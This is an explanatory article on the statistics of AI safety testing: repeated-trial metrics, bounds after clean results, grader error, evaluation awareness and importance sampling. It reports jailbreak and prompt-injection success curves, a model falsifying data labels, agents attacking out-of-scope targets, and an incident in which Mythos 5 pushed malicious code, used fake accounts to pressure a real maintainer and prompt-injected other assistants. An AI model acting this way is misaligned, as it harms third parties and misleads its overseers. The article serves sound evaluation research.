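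A developer with millions of users might claim that serious unauthorised actions occur in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. To support that claim, the developer needs a large, representative sample of real work and a severity level for each failure. Pass^k on a few hundred test tasks can't support it, however large k is, because the tasks may not include the situations in which serious failures occur.

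A customer may need a claim that an agent never fails, but only for serious failures. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 coding tasks a month and can't tolerate a single failure at level 3. The relevant figure for Astra is 53%, which is pass^k with k set to 1,000 and success defined as avoiding serious harm. It is calculated from a failure rate measured across many tasks, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

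## Whether repeated trials are independent

Calculations like this can go wrong if the failure rate differs from task to task or if one trial affects the next.

Differences between tasks can greatly change pass@10 and pass^10, even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of all its trials. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, retrying changes nothing, and pass@10 and pass^10 are both 50%. If it has an independent 50% chance of success on every trial of every task, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%.

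### The direction of the error

Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, gives the direction of the error. When tasks differ, putting their average rate into the formulas makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low. Write μ for the average of the per-trial rates p, and E[…] for an average over tasks. For any k above 1,

E[1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k

E[p^k] ≥ μ^k

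The two sides are equal only if every task has the same rate. When k = 2, the gap in both lines is the variance of p, which measures how widely the rates are spread. For the agent that always succeeds on half the tasks, the variance is 0.25, so pass^2 is 50%, whereas squaring the average rate of 50% would give 25%.

If the trials count harmful acts, a pass@k that is too high is cautious only for a prompt chosen at random. An attacker who can find the weakest prompt will do better than the average suggests. When an attack needs reliability, the error in pass^k understates the risk. A model that always completes the same half of its hacking tasks would be estimated to have almost no chance of completing a task ten times in a row.

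### Attack curves that flatten

Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the error can be. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reproduces the attackers' success rates from Anthropic's chart: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100. The 63% probably covers jailbreaks and other direct attacks by the user as well as hidden instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card has a separate chart for the combined attacks, and the Opus 4.6 card reports a 16.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts for hidden instructions alone, after corrections to the grading.

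The table compares this curve and three other results with what the formula predicts if every target is equally vulnerable and attempts are independent. The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 and are for models with reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's combined attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
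| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's combined attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gray Swan's combined attacks | 12.5% | 100 | practically 100% | 92.0% |
| Opus 4.5, web browsing | 6.4% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | practically 100% | 78.6% |

Opus 4.5's curve in Gray Swan's test is almost the same as if 63% of scenarios had a 7.5% chance of a breach on each attempt and the other 37% had none. Under that pattern, attackers would breach 4.7% of scenarios after 1 attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. But three points aren't enough to show that the 37% are safe. If each attempt on those scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the curve would look practically the same up to 100 attempts, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would breach 86% of all scenarios.

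In the browsing test, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. In the scenarios it breached at least once, about a third of its attempts worked, so successes were heavily concentrated in certain scenarios.

The 200-attempt results for computer use are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were apparently 14 targets. Single attempts succeeded less often against Opus 4.6 (17.8%) than against Opus 4.5 (28.0%), but within 200 attempts Shade had breached 11 of the 14 targets against each model.

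In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, success rates varied widely between scenarios. The baseline attacker made 50 attempts in each of 21 scenarios against a small open model. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such curves flatten. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over many problems, the chance of failure often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k, because the easy problems are soon solved and the remaining failures come from problems with tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data.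 Attackers broke it on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no resistant prompts to flatten its curve.

### A hundred tries at one prompt or one try at each of a hundred

Take a model that fails in 1% of trials on average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the differences between prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). For a prompt chosen at random, the chance of no failure in k tries is a product of k fractions:

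β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

With a beta distribution of α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the mean failure rate is 1%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 22%. If every prompt had a 1% failure rate, that chance would be 63%. Half the prompts have failure rates below 1 in 15,000, while the roughly 18% with rates above 1% produce 93% of all failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure therefore rises slowly with more tries, and even after 10,000 tries at a random prompt it is only about half.

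However, 63% is correct for 100 different prompts, each chosen at random and tried once. Each try then has a 1% chance of failure, even if some prompts fail more often than others, and one prompt's failure rate doesn't help predict the next one's. The table shows three ways to divide the 100 tries among prompts.

| How the tries are spread | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 tries at one prompt | 22% |
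| 10 tries at each of 10 prompts | 51% |
| 1 try at each of 100 prompts | 63% |

In every row, the expected number of failures is one. When all the tries use the same prompt, fewer sets of tries contain any failures, but those that do contain more of them on average.

The top row supports a claim about repetition, such as how often a company that runs the same job every night will see it fail. The bottom row supports a claim about varied work, such as how likely an agent is to get through 1,000 different coding tasks without serious harm. Raising the average to a power is correct for varied work if the tasks are independent draws from the same kind of work as the test. An evaluator who has run only a few prompts many times has little evidence for a claim about varied work.

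Differences between prompts can also change which of two attacks is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against the same model. One succeeded less often than the other on a single attempt but more often when each was allowed 15 attempts. Ranking them by average single-attempt success would have given the wrong order for an attacker willing to try that many times.

### When one trial changes the next

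Trials on the same prompt can look dependent when they aren't. In the beta example, a random prompt has a 1% chance of failing on the first trial. After 99 trials without a failure, its chance of failing on the hundredth is about 0.09%. The chance drops because the earlier trials are evidence that the prompt was one of the safe ones from the start, not because they made it safer.

Trials are truly dependent when one changes the probability of an outcome in another, or when a common cause affects both. For example, files left over from an earlier trial can affect a later one, and an overloaded server can spoil a whole batch. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats repeated responses as independent for convenience but warns that shared state and server problems may make them dependent. The margins of error would then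 be too narrow.

Trials are also dependent when an attacker learns from failed attempts, which is more dangerous because later attempts become more likely to succeed. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point to the next. The chance of success within ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the rate had stayed at 1%. Learning makes the curve steeper, while differences between targets make it flatter. The two effects could cancel out, so a curve that matches the formula doesn't prove that the trials are independent. Shade could refine its attacks on Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts, yet the curve was still much flatter than the formula predicts, so differences between the targets must have outweighed any learning.

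Different prompts can share a cause of failure too. For the malicious email sent to 1,000 inboxes, the 2% chance that every agent resists is correct only if the agents fail independently. Suppose instead that one email in a hundred fools 40% of agents and the rest fool nobody. The average success rate is still 0.4%, and the expected number of victims is still four. But the chance that no agent obeys is now 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases about 400 agents obey.

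To check for dependence, an evaluator has to record the order of the trials. If only the success rates differ between tasks, successes on a given task are equally likely to come early or late. Learning makes successes more common in later trials, and a server fault groups failures together. The unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k can't detect these patterns because they use only the number of successes. They are also unsuitable for an attacker who learns, because they treat ten attempts picked at random from a campaign of 200 as equivalent to the first ten. The evaluator should instead run several fresh campaigns of k attempts each.

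### Repeated runs of refusals and coding agents

Studies that run each prompt many times find that most prompts produce a given behavior on almost all runs or almost none, and fewer fall in between. In Larsen's tests, responses to most harmful requests got the same label on all 20 runs, and the requests with varying labels were concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

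Larsen's 20 runs covered four temperatures, so differences between them reflect both temperature and chance. At temperature 0, the label changed across five runs for 5 to 12% of requests. At temperature 1, it changed for 13 to 24%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports an experiment on 160 prompts in which average success rates were nearly equal at different temperatures, but repeated attempts gave very different results. Raising the temperature hardly changed the share of single attempts that succeeded. But it left fewer prompts with almost no chance of producing a harmful answer, so the share of prompts that produced one at least once over repeated attempts became very high.

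Broadwater ran about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models, first three times each and then 100 times, all at temperature 0. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. Some drop is expected because a longer test has more chances to catch a failure. Failure rates also varied widely between categories. Gemma 3N gave harmful answers in 5.4% of its 9,000 responses and GPT-OSS 20B in 1.3%, which Broadwater converts into about 5,400 and 1,300 harmful answers per 100,000 queries. These expected totals remain correct even if prompts differ or failures cluster, as long as real queries resemble the test prompts. The chance of having no failures at all is much more sensitive to differences between prompts and to clustering.

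Coding agents show the same pattern. The table compares two agents' results from Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs with the results we would expect if every problem were equally hard for a given agent.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5, predicted | pass@5, measured | pass^5, predicted | pass^5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

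Devstral-2 solves about half of the problems on all five attempts and about a quarter on none of them. From its average alone, one would expect it to solve one problem in ten on all five attempts and nearly every problem at least once.

Training can raise a model's average success rate without making many more tasks solvable. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on the business tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the business, but hardly changed the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. It mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. If these had been hacking tasks, an attacker with a single attempt would have gained much more from the fine-tuning than an attacker with 20.

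### Error margins from a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model keeps the differences between tasks separate from the luck of individual runs. It treats each result as two draws. The first picks a task, which comes with its own rate p, and the second decides whether a trial on that task succeeds. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

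(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance in rates between tasks, and the other term is the noise between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the noise, while more tasks reduce both terms.

In a simulated test with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was. To achieve a standard error of 2.5 points, an evaluator would need about 400 different tasks with one run each. But an evaluator can't measure how much success rates vary between tasks from one run per task, so estimating pass@k or pass^k for larger k also requires repeated runs.

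The same method gives a margin of error for pass@k and pass^k. The evaluator estimates the metric for each task and how much that estimate would vary if the runs were repeated. The margin of error for the average includes both this noise and the differences between tasks if the claim extends to other work of the same kind, but only the noise if the claim is limited to the tasks in the benchmark.

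A hierarchical model can also estimate the metrics for a k larger than the number of trials. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture of up to four beta distributions to the success counts from all tasks at once, then calculates pass^k as the average of p^k over the fitted distribution. The paper tests this on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, using 80 trials per task as the reference. With only ten trials per task, the estimates of pass^60 were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut (c/n)^k. When there were at least k trials, the unbiased formulas were more accurate than the fitted distribution.

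Small benchmarks still leave a lot of uncertainty. When Tironi and colleagues used five trials of each of 30 maths problems, their 95% confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals contained the 80-trial result for all 20 models, which suggests that the width was justified.

These intervals assume that trials on the same task are independent, so they do not account for leftover files or an attacker who learns. They also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Five trials per task give information about the averages of p through p^5, so any estimate of pass^60 relies on the assumed shape for the rest. For example, a single beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's results at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that attackers will breach about 85% of scenarios within 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%.

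## What a clean test result can show

Many safety tests end with no failures. The estimated failure rate is then zero, which is too low for any model that can fail. A more useful figure is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)^n. The higher q is, the less likely a clean result becomes, so the evaluator looks for the q at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

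(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost equal to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials. The approximation is poor for very small tests. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

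The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of tests this size would come out clean. A developer who tests many versions of a model can therefore get a clean result by luck. If 20 versions each fail in 0.3% of trials and each gets 1,000 trials, about one will come out clean on average, even though it is no safer than the others.

A clean result is also likely for some models that fail unacceptably often. An agent that goes seriously wrong on 6 in 10,000 tasks has a 55% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without a serious failure (0.9994^1000), but it would go seriously wrong about 600 times in a million tasks. Its failure rate is close to GPT-6 Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work.

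An evaluator needs 5,000 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 0.06%. But an agent whose true rate is just below 0.06% has only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.001%, nearly 60 times lower than the claimed limit. An evaluator who can run more trials can plan for a few failures instead, but then needs a bound that allows for them.

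### Bounds after a few failures

The first failure changes the estimated rate a great deal but changes the upper bound much less. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 3/N after no events in N observations, and 0.1/N to 4.7/N after one. The second interval is Bayesian and starts from a standard neutral assumption about the rate. One failure in a 1,000-run test would raise the upper bound from 0.3% to 0.47%.

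The Clopper–Pearson interval works for any number of failures. If there were x failures in n trials, its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Write X for the number of failures in a repeat of the test. The two ends solve

P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 when the rate is q_upper

P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 when the rate is q_lower

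where the chance of exactly i failures is C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i). Any statistics program can solve these equations. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses these probabilities directly, and it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time if the trials are independent. The interval puts 2.5% at each end, so after a clean test its upper end is 3.7/n. The rule of three puts all 5% at one end.

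The usual textbook margin, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, fails for rare events. After a clean test, the margin is zero. For 2 failures in 500 trials, it gives an interval of −0.15% to 0.95%, while the exact interval is 0.05% to 1.4%.

### Two outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had two outside groups test its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and counted how often it falsified data labels. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. UK AISI counted Astra's attacks on open-source software outside the challenge. Other models simulated all the tool responses, so Astra could not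 reach any real system.

| Test | Condition | Failures | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, false labels | Baseline | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Apollo, false labels | Prompt explains the harm | 0 of 20,000 | up to 0.015% |
| UK AISI, outside attacks | Internet not mentioned in the scope | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
| UK AISI, outside attacks | Scope stated more explicitly | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

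Apollo needed its large sample to catch Astra falsifying labels. If it had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 runs on the same task were enough, because Sol falsified labels in 36 of them.

Explaining the harm reduced falsification. At the baseline rate, 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 falsifications, and there were none. But the 0.015% bound applies only to one simulated task with that explanation in the prompt. Users who don't explain why accurate labels matter are closer to the baseline condition.

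The range for UK AISI's tests is probably too narrow for claims about new situations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the test with 100 scenarios, each run five times. The counts of 499 and 500 suggest that the earlier tests used the same design, and an evaluator learns less from repeated runs of 100 scenarios than from 500 different ones.

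The combined rate depends heavily on how often each condition occurs. If a tenth of instructions leave the scope vague and the rest are explicit, the weighted average of UK AISI's two rates is about 1.6%, and the vague instructions account for three quarters of the attacks. UK AISI designed these scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, so the 1.6% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. But a developer who tests only clear instructions could miss most of the failures.

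### Grader error

A grader, like an attacker's imperfect verifier, can raise more false flags than true ones when real failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe runs will produce about 50 false flags in 50,000 runs, even if the model never fails. More runs don't help, because the number of false flags grows in proportion and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate.

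Missed failures push the count the other way. Write s for the share of real failures that the grader catches and f for the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is q, the expected rate of flags is

r = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose a model fails in 0.05% of 50,000 runs, or 25 times. A grader that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe runs will flag about 15 real failures and 50 safe runs. The reported failure rate is then 0.13%, more than twice the true rate.

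An evaluator who knows s and f can calculate the true rate with q = (r − f)/(s − f). But when r is close to f, a small error in f can greatly change the estimate. For example, if the evaluator believes f is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the estimate falls from 0.05% to 0.017%.

As in attack tests, having people read every flagged run is safer. Here they would read 65 runs and confirm 15 failures, but the resulting estimate of 0.03% is too low because the grader missed ten others. Missed failures are much harder to find. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged runs and find no failures, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged runs could still be failures. That is about 150 in 50,000 runs, ten times as many as the grader caught.

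The alternative is to plant known failures and see how many the grader catches. If it catches 60%, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs becomes 3/(0.6 × n), so Apollo's 20,000 clean runs would give a bound of 0.025% instead of 0.015%. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make even this bound too low.

These errors affect how far to trust the results of OpenAI's simulated coding work. Astra received 34 serious flags. A false-flag rate of 0.1% would by itself have produced about 54, so the monitor's actual rate must be lower. But even a rate of 0.03% would make half of the 34 flags wrong. OpenAI says that every flag so far at the most severe level has been a false alarm or a response to an artificial test of the monitor.

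Evaluators can also miss failures by leaving relevant transcripts (records of runs) out of their search. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

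Some failures are harder to catch because the model's reasoning makes them look acceptable. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 justified its actions with invalid arguments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the incident because of this justification. A grader's accuracy can also change from one model to the next. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about being in a simulation because Astra reasons so differently from earlier models.

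### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing could not show that such software's failure rate was low enough. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running in parallel. If engineers change the software during that time, the earlier hours are not direct evidence about the new version.

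Butler and Finelli considered two ways round the problem. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fixed faults, but this still required far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The failure rates multiply only if the versions fail independently, and in experiments, different teams' programs had often failed on the same inputs. Showing that the versions were independent enough would also have taken an impractical amount of testing.

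A similar problem arises when a developer relies on a monitor to catch a model's failures. If the model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one case in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in a million tasks. But if the reasoning that leads the model to misbehave also misleads the monitor, as it probably would have in the Mythos 5 case, the true rate could be close to one in 10,000.

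AI evaluators can run trials faster than aircraft engineers could, so they can test for lower failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At $1 a trial, this would cost $3 million, and testing for a rate below one in a billion would cost $3 billion. In OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged nothing at the most severe level. If it missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such misbehavior is about one in 18,000, which would still allow about 550 cases in 10 million tasks.

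Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an evaluator starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it after each result. They showed that if an evaluator begins with no knowledge of the rate, a long period without failures supports only about an even chance of another period just as long. For separate trials, if every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones is

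(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, this gives a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean and a 9% chance for the next 10,000.

A Bayesian would reply that evaluators rarely start with no knowledge. They may know how the developer trained the model and how similar models have behaved in use. Suppose this evidence is worth 9,000 clean trials. After 1,000 real ones, the chance that the next 1,000 will be clean is then 91%, compared with 50% without the earlier evidence. Most of the confidence now comes from that evidence, so the evaluator has to justify it at least as carefully as the test. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence can help, but doubted that it could justify claims far beyond what testing supports. Someone who believes in a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a feasible test must have been nearly convinced of it beforehand.

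AI developers already combine tests with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undiscovered misalignment is unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and partly because of how it trained the current ones. Experience with earlier models is a reasonable basis for a prior if behaviour doesn't change abruptly between versions.

### When a model recognises the test

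The rule of three assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, makes the same point about robots and drones. A bound from simulated testing holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the test conditions occur as often as they do in real operation. If either assumption is wrong, more trials can tighten the bound but can't make it valid for real operation.

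Evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt the first assumption. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, Apollo found mentions of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples of Astra's written reasoning, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the "max" setting. Given this level of awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

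A simple calculation shows how awareness weakens a clean result. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share w of the trials. Only the remaining trials are informative, so the bound becomes

3 / (n × (1 − w))

If w, the share of runs in which the model recognised the test, was 50.6% in Apollo's label task, 20,000 clean runs bound the failure rate at 0.03% instead of 0.015%. That is still low, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so w may be higher. If w was 99%, the bound is 1.5%, and if it was 100%, there is no bound. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that w is below some limit short of 100% to bound the failure rate.

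Awareness can also make a model look worse. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them because it expects no harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 89% of runs in UK AISI's later tests, Astra stated in its reasoning that tool results were fabricated. Astra could have behaved differently on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge, and Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

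The lack of a person to answer questions may have had a similar effect. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this reply as permission, which a real operator might have refused.

Changing a test can move its result outside the original confidence interval. After the first tests of Astra, UK AISI made the simulation more realistic and gave the model that ran it more turns to fix mistakes. Astra then attempted to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, well above the first version's interval of 9 to 15%, though the two versions may also have counted attacks differently. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" again reduced attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios,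 from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a sixfold drop compared with a thirtyfold drop in the first version.

A clean result on one test may not carry over to a closely related one. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But in a related test, UK AISI had found Astra attacking targets outside its assigned scope in 12% of runs. OpenAI notes that its test covers only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

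### The Mythos 5 incident and its replays

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of what models do when the targets are real. UK AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an exact interval of 10 to 36%. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and Mythos 5 ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

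In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. It described the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, as a "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

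Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the run in a simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 had been mistaken about the maintainer. They started just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it a summary of its earlier work, edited to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and the internet connection was live. Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of the 25 replays that used all 16 edits. By the exact version of the rule of three, its attack rate under these conditions was at least 89%.

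When the researchers stopped and asked Mythos 5 directly, it took about four edits for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So its answers to questions did not reliably predict its actions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was probably a form of motivated reasoning, because its invalid arguments always favoured continuing the task.

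The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common this behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
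| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the two clean results would put upper bounds on the attack rate of 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. Neither result is good evidence that the model would show restraint elsewhere. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, which a more capable model might have overcome. GPT-5.5's two successors in the table attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, so a prediction based on its clean record would have badly underestimated their attack rates.

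Opus 5.5 usually gave the right reason for not attacking, that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the Claude models newer than Mythos 5 were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The decline in attacks after Mythos 5 could come from better alignment, better recognition of tests or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to alignment. Another 3,000 runs of Opus 5.5 without an attack would lower the upper bound on its attack rate to about 0.1%, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

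### Would the test have found the problem?

A clean result is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, because it recognises the test or because the grader misses its failures, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 8.6%.

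METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this doubt about Anthropic's evidence in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

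The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing that the risk was low will also weaken as models become more capable, even if every alignment test stays clean.

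## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it above with the rule of three, because the evaluator has to see enough failures to estimate the rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million runs.

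Researchers have developed several methods since 2024 that need fewer samples than direct sampling. Most make failures more common and then correct the estimate for the increase. Others count more common failures and extrapolate from them to rarer ones.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws answers from an altered model that fails more often than the original. Each failure gets a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer divided by the probability that the altered model would. If p and q are these two probabilities, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from n answers is

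rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of h × p/q

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an evaluator who can read both models' token probabilities can calculate every weight.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers, A and B.

| Harmful answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |

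The true failure rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, so 1,000 answers from the original model would probably include no failures. 1,000 answers from the altered model would include about 200 copies of A and 100 of B. The weights of these 300 failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.01%, the true rate.

The estimate is right on average for any altered model that can produce every failure the original can, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose the altered model gives answer B only once in 10,000 answers, so that B's weight is 0.8. A sample of 1,000 answers then has a 90% chance of including no B, in which case the estimate is 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. If B appears once, the estimate is 0.082%, about eight times the true rate. An evaluator who gets the low estimate will have seen about 200 failures with equal weights and no sign that the main failure is missing.

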